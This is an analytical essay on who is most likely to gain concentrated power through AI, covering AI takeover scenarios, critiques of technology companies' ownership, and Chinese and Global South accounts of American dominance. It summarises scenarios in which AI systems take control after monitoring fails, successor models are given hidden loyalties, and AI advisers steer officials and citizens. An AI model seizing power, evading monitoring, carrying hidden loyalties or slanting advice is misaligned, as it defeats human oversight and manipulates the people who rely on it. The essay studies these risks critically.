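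Unlike most scenario writers, the team gives numbers. Its members' guesses at the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, the overall range would be 1% to 10%. The team would go higher if it also counted small groups. These guesses cover only CEOs, so they don't show whether a president is more or less likely to succeed.

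In Hadshar's scenario for 80,000 Hours, the executives of Apex AI and another firm come to steer a merged American programme called Project Fortress, and the president fails to check them. In 2032 he tries to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, which would put 60% of the computing power for American AI in one firm. The programme's council produces economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese lead if he succeeds. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, usually less advanced versions of the Apex or Paradox models, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal quietly fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council, but they don't need to.

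In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, Dr Reeves runs a merged American project called Project Prometheus. Elsewhere in the report, they present three much shorter stories side by side, one each for an AI project, an army and a government.

In the AI project, some engineers want the models to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity. The models will therefore carry out legal but unethical orders, such as inserting hidden loyalties into their successors. In the army, designers train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In the government, a popular president replaces officials with loyal AI despite resignations and a media outcry, and the judges allow it.

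The table gives the answers to the four questions for each of the longer stories.

| Story | Who gains the lead | Who tries to take control | Which check fails | Who holds power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain, an American company | Agent-4 and its successor | Monitoring, the committee and the president | AI systems |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain, after a forced merger | Possibly some committee members | Congress and the courts, largely shut out | The committee, which may or may not give power back |
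| Chief-executive story | OpenBrain | Its chief executive | Internal security, then audits by rivals | The chief executive, behind a figurehead president |
| Project Prometheus | A merged American project | Dr Reeves, its head | Checks inside the project | Dr Reeves, if the coup succeeds |
| Project Fortress | Apex AI, inside a merged American programme | Apex and Paradox executives, by steering advice | The president and public information | The executives |

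In every story, an American company or project has the lead. In four of the five rows, the government or its programme merges American AI development into one project, which gives a small group the chance to take power. The president is more often a weak check or an unwitting helper than the person who takes over.

### How far to trust a ranking read from a story

Adding detail makes a story feel more likely but makes it less likely to be true, because every added event also has to happen. If each of the four assumptions in the chief-executive story had an independent 70% chance of being true, all four would hold only 24% of the time. The story also requires employees to grant access, audits to fail and a friendly president to win an election, which lowers the probability further.

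A scenario that follows a single path also leaves out rivals who may be nearly as likely to take power. If a chief executive had a 6% chance of taking over, a president 5% and a small group 5%, a writer who wanted the most likely villain would choose the chief executive, even though the other two had a combined chance of 10%. The AI Futures Project warns policymakers against anchoring too heavily on its story, and says that the head of state of the United States or China, or a small group, could take over instead. A commenter on the story asked for versions with an American president, a feuding committee, and two or three evenly matched companies.

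*AI 2027* shows how easily the last column of the table could change. If two members of the ten-person committee switch sides, a 6–4 vote to continue becomes a 6–4 vote to slow down, and humans survive. The two endings imply very different rankings of the actors.

Drama may also distort the choice of villain. The president in Davidson's scenario simply insists that the army's machines obey him. He needs less luck than a chief executive with a secret plan, but his plain route to power makes a less dramatic story, which may be part of why presidents are rarer as villains in these scenarios.

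The stories also don't independently support one another. Hadshar co-wrote the report in which Dr Reeves appears. The AI Futures Project says its chief-executive story draws heavily on that report, and thanks Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for comments. So the merger that recurs in the table may be one group's idea repeated several times.

The stories also differ in how realistic their authors claim they are. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*, so their choices are better evidence of what they expect, but they call it one of many possible futures and say they considered many other branches. They don't recommend the events of either ending. The AI Futures Project wrote about a power-hungry chief executive "out of completeness" and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. Hadshar calls her scenario very stylised.

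The most reliable evidence of a scenario's implied ranking is probably what stays the same when the outcome changes. "AI 2027" has a different winner in each of its two endings, but in both the United States leads, the CCP loses control of its own AI, and the White House matters more than Congress. This suggests that American insiders are a likelier source of domination by humans than Beijing, but it doesn't settle whether a president or a chief executive is the bigger danger.

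### What the authors have revised since 2025

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer. In July 2025 they revised the median for that system to a year and a half later, though they still thought 2027 was a serious possibility. In a November 2025 note, they added that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive.

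Slower AI progress could change who ends up in control. The AI Futures Project expects the core of its chief-executive story to carry over to other timelines. That seems reasonable for hidden loyalties, which stay hidden or not depending on how well anyone can test a model. It seems less reasonable for the failure of Congress, which in *AI 2027* happens partly because events move so fast. When the opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI, the vice-president answers that Congress would be much too slow. A few extra years would weaken that answer. They might also give rival companies time to catch up, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is harder for one group to take over when several developers are close together.

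In 2026 the team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cautious decade of solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. The 2040 date isn't a new forecast, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately optimistic about governments, since it assumes they follow his team's recommendations.

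These later works add to the team's list of possible rulers more than they reorder it. *AI 2027* ended with AI systems or a committee in control, and the chief-executive story added a single person. Plan A shows more clearly whom the team wants to restrain. The essay counts AI power concentrated in countries and companies among the problems a slowdown could reduce, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and it calls for several companies in several countries to advance slowly and in the open. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* instead put half the world's AI computing power into one American project. The team has since described the extreme consolidation of power in that project's committee as "less-than-desirable".

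Kokotajlo also wants companies to be transparent about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. Transparency would make it much harder for a chief executive to retrain a model in secret, but it would do less to stop a president who openly demanded obedient AI and had the votes in Congress to get it.

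## Ranking by ownership: technology companies and their owners

In the scenarios, somebody takes power after AI has become far stronger than it is today. Several economists, journalists and critics of the technology industry think power is already concentrating in large technology companies and the few people who own or run them. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, which some of them see mainly as a story that helps the companies raise money and avoid regulation.

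The AI Now Institute, an American research group, makes the case at greatest length. Its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that the industry's plans for AI would disenfranchise large parts of the public whether or not the technology works well. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT professors who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, blame concentrated corporate power in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks the owners of digital platforms have become a new ruling class. Karen Hao, a journalist, compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025).

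None of these writers gives an ordered list, so their ranking must be inferred from their recommendations. Brennan and colleagues want to break up big companies, strengthen workers' organisations and stop the industry from evaluating itself. They call the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. They propose nothing to contain China and treat the race with it largely as an argument companies use to get subsidies. This puts the companies first and the US government second.

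They also use "power" for things much smaller than a coup, such as control over wages, prices, research and public services. Hadshar's standard for extreme power concentration is much higher. The two sides can therefore agree about most of the facts and still disagree about whether power concentration has begun.

### Chips, cloud, data and distribution

Around 2012, it became clear that existing algorithms worked much better with more data and computing power. Brennan and colleagues say the biggest technology companies moved quickly to protect their lead in both and to hire the best researchers. The industry has since treated scale as the main route to progress, which suits the few firms that can afford it.

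In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like challengers to the established companies. Two years later the main companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). A start-up without datacentres has to rent computing power from a cloud company, which may also sell a competing model. The start-up then has to reach customers, often through a browser, phone or office program that another big company owns. Google's antitrust case gave some evidence of this dependence. The US Justice Department proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, then asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which OpenAI offered to buy.

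Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, compares the cloud companies to water suppliers, which economists call natural monopolies because one supplier can serve a whole city more cheaply than several can. The comparison is imperfect, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for cloud customers and all buy chips from Nvidia. The industry has few owners, but their interests often conflict. Nvidia, for example, encourages governments to build their own AI infrastructure, which Brennan and colleagues see as a way for it to rely less on the cloud companies.

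The cost of competing keeps the number of owners low. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Their planned spending for 2026 is roughly thirty times the €20 billion that the European Commission's InvestAI initiative has to build large European datacentres for training models.

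Brennan and colleagues also thought that the boom was a bubble, and that the companies' power was inflated and open to disruption. In June 2025 they noted that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion while investors valued it at $61.5 billion. They saw no profitable uses of AI on the horizon, a judgement that now looks dated. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, more than the company's entire valuation in their report. That revenue may not bring a profit, and the spending may still turn out to be excessive. But if the AI business is sounder than they thought, their warning about its owners' power becomes stronger.

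Ownership of the newest companies is especially narrow. According to an essay quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), most of the $150 billion or more that OpenAI and Anthropic raised came from venture capital, private equity and other countries' sovereign wealth funds, which most people can't invest in. The two companies employ only a few thousand people, compared with more than 200,000 at Microsoft. Few people therefore receive their profits or wages.

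### From wealth to political influence

Acemoglu and Johnson think economic and political power can reinforce each other. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their book, people who benefit from AI can use their gains to acquire political influence, reducing wider democratic participation. They could then use that influence to protect their position.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *It's time to rechart the course of technology* that corporate power does the most damage by steering technology towards automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising. Their historical example is the British textile industry, where new machines made factory owners rich in the eighteenth century while workers' incomes stagnated for almost 100 years. A company that decides what kind of AI to build can therefore shape millions of people's working lives without government permission.

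The clearest examples of political influence in *Artificial Power* concern regulation. Sam Altman told Congress that regulating AI was essential, and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety rule. In 2024 much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews for the most advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it, and he vetoed it. The European Union later dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

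These cases show that companies lobby and often win, but it is harder to show that lobbying decided the result. Legislators may have believed the California bill would hurt innovation. The industry also wasn't united, since Anthropic first opposed the bill but later said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. California and New York have since passed AI safety laws, which suggests that companies can delay and weaken rules more easily than prevent them.

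Companies also gain influence when their people take government jobs. Jacob Helberg of the data company Palantir co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology executives and lawmakers together, and then became an under secretary in the Trump administration. Brennan and colleagues regard him as one of many industry representatives in important policy jobs. Companies can also move into the state through contracts. Varoufakis (2026), in *Palantir and the New Order*, says that technology owners are "colonising the state" by connecting their systems to the tax office and the Pentagon, and gives Palantir and Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as examples. Much of that essay is a sarcastic paraphrase of a post by Palantir, so it is better evidence of Varoufakis's fears than of the company's intentions.

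### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Brennan and colleagues call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve nearly every problem, almost anything done to build it seems justified. Eric Schmidt, for example, dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate because he doubted people would ever coordinate to solve climate change. Expectations of AGI also attract investment, give officials an excuse not to deal with the harm that existing systems do, and make engineers the supposed experts on medicine and education, ahead of nurses and teachers. The goal is vague enough to serve commercial purposes, and one agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

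The companies have used competition with China in a similar way. Brennan and colleagues say that the industry used it to oppose a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, companies have used it to ask for subsidies and looser rules, and OpenAI has said that national security requires allowing AI developers to train on copyrighted work. In a passage from her book, published on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, Hao writes that colonial empires likewise justified their quest for power by the need to compete with other empires.

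On this view, warnings about extinction help the industry too. They make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage governments to work with the companies on voluntary safety standards. This criticism applies to many people who rank actors by their ability to stage a coup, since they assume that AI will become extremely powerful.

However, a prediction can be convenient and still be true. Brennan and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI has improved a lot since then, so the survey is weak evidence today. Talk of danger doesn't always speed up the industry either, as Amodei's September call for a slower pace shows.

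The two camps' proposals are more alike than their arguments. Brennan and colleagues want rules that assume companies can't be trusted, and Davidson and colleagues want independent audits and limits on what a chief executive can do alone. Both sets of proposals would reduce the power of the same executives. The two camps disagree about who should design the rules, because Brennan and colleagues object to letting industry insiders set safety standards.

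### Companies, a class or an ideology?

These writers agree that a few people in technology have too much power, but they explain it differently.

| Author | Who or what is to blame | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | Dominant technology companies and the billionaires behind them | Cloud computing, data, access to customers and government support |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | A small elite with a narrow vision of technology | Corporate wealth and the ability to persuade |
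| Varoufakis | A class that owns "cloud capital" | Machines that influence behaviour and collect rent |
| Hao | AI companies acting as empires | Other people's data, land, labour and knowledge |
| Gebru and Torres | The ideology behind the pursuit of AGI | Systems that centralise power, and the language of safety |

Varoufakis (2026), in *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, defines cloud capital as networked machines that produce nothing for sale but change how people behave. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa learns its user's tastes, gains trust by giving useful advice, and then recommends something to buy. Amazon takes up to 40% of the price of a product it did not make, a share Varoufakis calls "cloud rent". He thinks cloud capital gives its owners power over consumers, workers and the ordinary companies that need the platform to reach buyers.

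Yanis Varoufakis concludes that platforms have replaced markets. He compares Amazon to Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry, because an algorithm decides which buyers meet which sellers. He calls the new system technofeudalism, though he doesn't mean that the world is returning to the Middle Ages. He expects the owners of cloud capital to dominate older kinds of capitalist.

Evgeny Morozov, another critic of the technology industry, objects that Google is an ordinary capitalist firm that invests heavily to produce search results. Varoufakis answers that Google doesn't sell those results to the people who search, so they aren't commodities. If Morozov is right, technology owners are one group of rich capitalists among several, whereas Varoufakis would rank them as a class above the rest. But sellers can depend on a platform under either theory. Varoufakis, drawing on the writer Cory Doctorow,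 says that a business earning even a tenth of its revenue through Google can find it too costly to leave.

Acemoglu and Johnson care more about what the powerful believe. In VoxEU's *Power and progress* (2023), Acemoglu says that he worries about a "vision oligarchy", in which a small group decides which path technology takes, rather than an economic one. In *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, he and Johnson describe an "AI illusion", the belief that brilliant engineers should make important decisions because ordinary people can't understand them. Their example is a Facebook study, published in 2014, that showed nearly 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week without asking them. The study illustrates the attitude they criticise well, but it lends less support to Varoufakis's claims about changing behaviour, because the effects on what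 users wrote were very small.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, put more weight on ideology than the others. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, most of whose followers hope that technology will radically improve or transform humanity. They trace the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and "centralize power", while talk of safety helps the makers avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and can be tested for safety.

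Several of the people and groups who warn about AI-enabled coups belong to these movements, including 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism. Gebru and Torres would therefore see some of the published rankings as part of the problem. But the origin of an idea doesn't show what its present supporters believe, and many investors back AGI because they expect to make money. Ideology also doesn't easily explain why companies with no particular interest in longtermism spend as much on AI as those whose founders care about it.

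Hao's comparison of AI companies to empires combines several of these explanations. She told Bianet that the companies take land for datacentres and people's data for training, exploit labour, and hire most of the top researchers. Because of that hiring, the public and governments learn about AI mostly from the companies that sell it. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power”*, also think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. The comparison with empires has also led critics to describe the industry's effect on poorer countries as digital colonialism.

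Ranking by company doesn't show that one person can control a firm without owning most of it. Jeff Bezos holds less than a tenth of Amazon's shares, though Varoufakis writes that he owns the company. Cohen (2025), a law professor, attributes the power of "tech oligarchs" partly to inventive use of corporate law. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes, so other investors can't remove him even though they receive most of the profits. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) names Musk, Bezos, Peter Thiel and Zuckerberg as "quasi-sovereign" actors. It ranks individual owners, whose influence may extend across several companies and countries.

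Acemoglu has more recently spread the blame beyond technology. Angelo (2026) reports in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’* that Acemoglu sees Donald Trump as a symptom of an older decay in American democracy. In his new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu also blames the educated elite, according to *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler). He still worries about technology companies but doesn't think restraining them would be enough.

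### Do companies need armies?

Amodei ranks AI companies last because they aren't states. No technology company commands an army, runs courts or collects taxes, and a government can arrest a company's executives.

The scholars reply that a company can greatly influence a government that depends on its systems. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that decides which claims to investigate. The supplier's choices now affect who keeps their benefits. After a few years, the agency has lost the staff who did this work, so it can't easily cancel the contract. The supplier has gained power over citizens without breaking a law or threatening anyone, and a court may struggle to work out how the software reached a decision.

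Cohen told the Harvard Kennedy School that large technology companies have acquired "an infrastructural kind of power" that reaches into people's lives, the economy and government. In *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*, a review of her work, Cofone (2026) says that such power moves governance from public law into private infrastructure and that AI speeds up this shift. *Infrastructural Capture*, a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), applies the idea to the United States. It says that the government increasingly performs core executive functions through private systems, which shape what it can know, decide and do. Earlier corporations sold the state weapons or lent it money, but they didn't run the systems through which officials made their decisions.

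This is a good reply to the claim that companies are harmless without armies, but it doesn't show that they could defeat a state that turned against them. A supplier can influence thousands of small decisions as long as nobody important objects, but officials who noticed could seize its datacentres or order it to continue the service. Infrastructural power is therefore better suited to concentrating power gradually, as in Hadshar's story about advisers, than to seizing control suddenly. Companies could reasonably rank low on a list of likely coup plotters and still top a list of those likely to concentrate power slowly.

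### Would competition spread the gains?

If many companies sell equally good AI, no owner can charge much for it or use it to control people. DeepSeek made this seem more likely in January 2025, when it released a cheap model that performed about as well as the leading American ones. Optimists can also point to open models, which anybody with enough computing power can run.

Varoufakis accepts that DeepSeek hurt companies that sell AI by subscription, and predicts they will have to change their business or fail. But he expects the large platforms to make money from AI assistants that people come to depend on emotionally. An assistant that remembers years of conversation would be painful to leave, even if a competitor's were better. He sees an early sign in Instacart, a grocery delivery company that charges customers different prices according to what it knows about them. This makes prices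 hard to compare, so competition no longer keeps them down.

The growth in Anthropic's reported revenue is so far evidence against Varoufakis's argument about subscriptions. His claim about emotional dependence is still a forecast, and Instacart's pricing is not evidence for or against it. People could switch to a competitor more easily if they could take their data and conversation history with them. Varoufakis recommends interoperability laws, which would require different companies' systems to work together, and regards them as a small first step towards new rules on who may own data and cloud capital.

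Brennan and colleagues reply that when AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and much of that use runs on the big companies' computers. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, welcomed DeepSeek's efficiency for this reason. Competition between AI models could therefore lower prices for users while leaving the cloud companies as powerful as before. An open model gives its users more independence only if they can run it outside those companies' clouds.

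### Can governments and voters restrain the owners?

Governments have restrained technology companies several times. American export controls closed part of the world market to Nvidia, which lobbied against them, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic in a dispute over military use. Brennan and colleagues themselves describe companies giving in to the Trump administration's political demands, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies are in charge.

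Antitrust law has been less effective. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case let the company keep Chrome, though he ordered it to share some data with competitors. Two months later another judge ruled against the government in its case against Meta. Brennan and colleagues had predicted that these cases wouldn't address the main source of the AI industry's power. They thought the Trump administration was more interested in what it saw as censorship by online platforms, and that it wanted American AI companies to grow as fast as possible.

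Voters can also defeat rich owners. An article reposted by Conservative Article Annals (2026) notes that New York City elected Zohran Mamdani, a socialist who campaigned on taxing the wealthy, and that the state then adopted a tax on expensive second homes. A proposed one-time tax in California would take 5% of billionaires' fortunes. The article concludes that "oligarchy" has become an excuse for the left's defeats. Talking Points Memo adds that technology owners seem not to understand how quickly politics can turn against them, since Republicans may also try to direct voters' anger at them.

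These examples show that billionaires don't control elections, though a tax on second homes is a minor defeat for somebody worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Several billionaires left California to avoid the proposed tax, an option few other taxpayers have. Elections also don't usually decide who supplies an army's software or how a company trains its models, and those decisions matter most for the argument about infrastructure.

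The strongest objection to ranking companies first may be that they seldom act against the state. *US Big Tech and the US Government*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, calls the two "frenemies" who decide together, behind closed doors, what technology society needs. The government can punish a company, and the company can make itself hard to replace, so each has a reason to cooperate. Brennan and colleagues describe a similar bargain, in which companies get subsidies and light regulation and the government gets military AI and growth. Anyone who ranks "big tech" and "the US government" separately must decide which to blame for choices they made together.

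## Ranking by global dominance: Chinese and Global South accounts of the United States

Many Chinese officials and scholars treat American companies and the American government as parts of one power and blame both. They rank the United States first because its companies supply the chips, cloud services and software that much of the world uses, and its government can cut off that supply. Several governments and politicians in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) share some of this complaint, but they don't all blame the same actor.

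These accounts give the most weight to a country's dominance in the world order. The danger is that one country can decide which AI everyone else may have and on what terms, even without a coup or superintelligence. Davidson also gives special weight to the leading country, but his reason is that whoever seized power there might go on to control the world.

### Official Chinese texts

The Chinese government's *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which the state newspaper China Daily carried in February 2023, accuses the United States of "monopoly and suppression" in technology. It cites the more than 1,000 Chinese companies on American sanctions lists, Huawei's loss of its supply of chips and operating systems, and American lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chips and related equipment. It presents Japan as a precedent, since Japanese chipmakers' market share fell from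 50% to 10% after Washington forced a trade agreement on the country in the 1980s. That fall took about thirty years, and South Korean competition also contributed to it.

Chinese texts about AI governance are less direct. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in October, opposes disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but Washington had tightened its chip export rules the same week. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, which seems to mean the American-led chip alliances that the February text attacks by name.

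The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the ministry published that July, was milder still. It doesn't use the words "monopoly" or "hegemony". It calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and for the leaders in AI to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing countries. Premier Li Qiang spoke more sharply on the same day. According to eNCA's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, he said that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would leave AI to a few countries and a few companies. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reported that he called this an "exclusive game". Li therefore included companies among the possible monopolists, which the ministry's 2023 text doesn't do explicitly.

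China's president, Xi (2026), said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a July speech in Shanghai, that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also warned against "new historical injustice" and against putting one country's security above that of others. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* notes that he avoided naming Washington, while Chinese state media accuse the United States of trying to build an "AI Iron Curtain". Only the United States fits Xi's description, so the speech implicitly ranks it first.

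Xi's remedy is to give more countries access to AI, largely through China. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes, regional centres for applying AI, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also praised the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*, 29 countries signed the founding agreement with China, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. These measures could reduce other countries' dependence on the United States but also create dependence on China.

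### Beijing's account of the September 2026 dialogue

Chinese officials spoke of the United States as a partner after Xi's state visit there in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. It said the "next round" would be in November, but the US administration considers those talks the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

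The American account of the visit also uses "super intelligence" where China uses "artificial intelligence". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson accepts the difference and adds that AI is still developing. The spokesperson thus avoids endorsing the idea that a decisive form of AI is close. Aschenbrenner and Amodei base much of their case for an American lead on that idea.

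None of these reports mentions hegemony. On 28 September ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further towards a partnership, saying that China and the United States had "the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

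The change of tone may be ordinary diplomacy after a successful visit. It may also suggest that Beijing objects less to a few countries having most of the power than to not being one of them. A poorer country might worry about the two strongest AI powers settling the rules between themselves, even if both promise to consult the United Nations afterwards.

### Cai Cuihong's account of digital hegemony

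Chinese scholars explain the charge in more detail than officials do. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, published an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal, after Trump and Xi met in May 2026. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated it in *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. She defines digital hegemony as a few countries turning their advantages in technology, platforms, data, rules and storytelling into a system for dominating the world. She calls the United States its "principal representative".

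In Cai's account, each American advantage strengthens the next. American companies lead in technologies such as Nvidia's AI chips and the software that engineers use to design chips. Their platforms extend that lead to foreign markets and collect data there that improves the technology further. American influence over trade rules and technical standards then makes the arrangement hard to leave. She cites the 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure that went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the third quarter of 2025.

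To show how commercial dominance becomes state power, Cai points to export controls, laws that make companies hand over data stored abroad, and sanctions that reach businesses in other countries. Suppose a government keeps its tax records on an American cloud. If Washington sanctioned its finance ministry, the cloud company would have to comply, and the ministry might need years to move the records elsewhere. Even if Washington never imposed sanctions, the ministry would have to consider the threat in any dispute with the United States.

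Some of Cai's evidence is weaker than it looks. The 63% includes spending by customers in the United States, a huge market, so it doesn't show how much any poor country depends on these companies. A better measure would be the share of a government's essential services that it couldn't move to another supplier within about a year. Cai also cites a 2015 American law on sharing cybersecurity information to link companies' data to national security. That law mostly concerns voluntary reports about cyber threats, so laws that compel companies to retrieve data stored abroad would support her argument better.

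Tracking People's Daily objects that Cai barely distinguishes American companies from the American state, although Anthropic and Nvidia have both clashed with the government. The newsletter adds that her account will persuade many people anyway, partly because of American policy over the past ten years. It also quotes a manifesto by an influential American chief executive who thinks Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the nation.

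The newsletter also observes that the article gives Qiushi's readers, who are mostly Chinese officials, a reason to keep spending on Chinese replacements for American technology even when that is expensive for Chinese companies. If officials accept that reasoning, selling American chips to China is unlikely to make the country dependent on them, which supports Horowitz's doubts about the H200 sales.

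Cai's emphasis changes with her readers. In *Widening scope of digital and AI governance*, an August article for the English-language China Daily, Cai (2026) argues that the two countries can expand communication to reduce shared risks. She cites a Chinese paper to the United Nations on AI-related cyber risks and a lower threshold for cyber conflict between states, dangers that can exist without any country being dominant. *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power") (Cai and Wang, 2026) examines how American AI strategy has changed in Trump's second term and mentions other Chinese research on how the "technology right" influences his policy. Chinese scholars therefore study divisions inside the United States, even though the Qiushi article leaves them out.

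### Other Chinese scholars

Some Chinese Marxists give companies a more central role. Hu Ying, who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in *数字帝国主义视阈下美国的数字霸权批判* ("A critique of American digital hegemony as digital imperialism") that large multinational technology companies have become the centre of a new imperialism. Hu thinks these "digital oligarchs" arose from capital's tendency to concentrate and expand abroad. In Hu's account, they extract data, fence off parts of the digital world as landowners once enclosed common land, and use technical aid to gain control in poorer countries.

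Like Varoufakis, she starts from who owns the technology. But she also treats American hegemony as the main form of this imperialism, so the state stays high in her implied ranking. She concludes that people should resist the seizure of data by "any country", which would include China.

Chen Jian of Donghua University argues in *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对* ("The causes of digital colonialism in the AI era and China's response") that AI will benefit humanity if China leads its development and bring disaster if Western capitalist powers do. He attributes digital colonialism to capital's need to expand and to capitalist countries' efforts to shift their economic crises abroad. His evidence for China's better conduct is the Digital Silk Road, its programme of building digital infrastructure in other countries. But companies that build infrastructure abroad also gain influence there, and a government's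 stated ideals are weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could restrain it.

*Theoretical Responses to Algorithmic Power's Intervention in Global Governance* (2026), another Chinese article, published by a Fudan research centre in July, comes closer to a danger that the official texts barely examine. It attributes power to whoever controls data, sets standards or runs the systems that others delegate decisions to. Its abstract names no country and describes a change in the balance of power among governments, international organisations, technology companies and civil society.

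On this account, a government could lose authority by choosing to rely on algorithms, even ones from its own country's companies. China's official texts often state that AI should stay under human control, but they give little detail about who should control it. The 2023 initiative calls for clearer "power boundaries" for organisations involved in AI but doesn't define them.

### Digital colonialism and the Global South

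The comparison with colonialism is that poorer countries supply raw materials, here data and cheap labour, and then buy back the finished products. Cai, writing about data, says that the United States confines developing countries to using other people's AI, supplying internet traffic and buying services, while most of the profit goes abroad. Hao's account of AI companies as empires adds exploited labour and land for datacentres.

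The comparison is strongest where a country contributes a lot and has no realistic way to build or choose an alternative. It is weaker if the imported AI helps local businesses earn more than they pay for it, which can happen even when most of the profit goes to foreign owners. The argument would also apply to a Chinese firm that collected an African country's data and kept the profits.

Leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the leaders called for open-source AI, worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge, and governance led by the United Nations. The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* lists their principles as sovereignty,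 development and ethical responsibility.

Sun (2025), in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, a report for Chinese state television, calls the statement the first AI governance document that the group's leaders had agreed on. In its general declaration, quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025), the group asks that governance "address the needs of all countries". These complaints about unequal access don't amount to agreement that the United States is the most dangerous actor.

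The host country's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, said AI shouldn't become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. His statement ranks rich owners first, whatever their nationality, and is closer to Brennan and colleagues than to Qiushi. Brazil had recently been in a dispute with one such owner. In 2024 its Supreme Court blocked Musk's platform X for more than five weeks, until the company obeyed its orders. A large developing country could therefore still enforce its law against an American platform, though replacing a cloud provider or chip supplier would be much harder.

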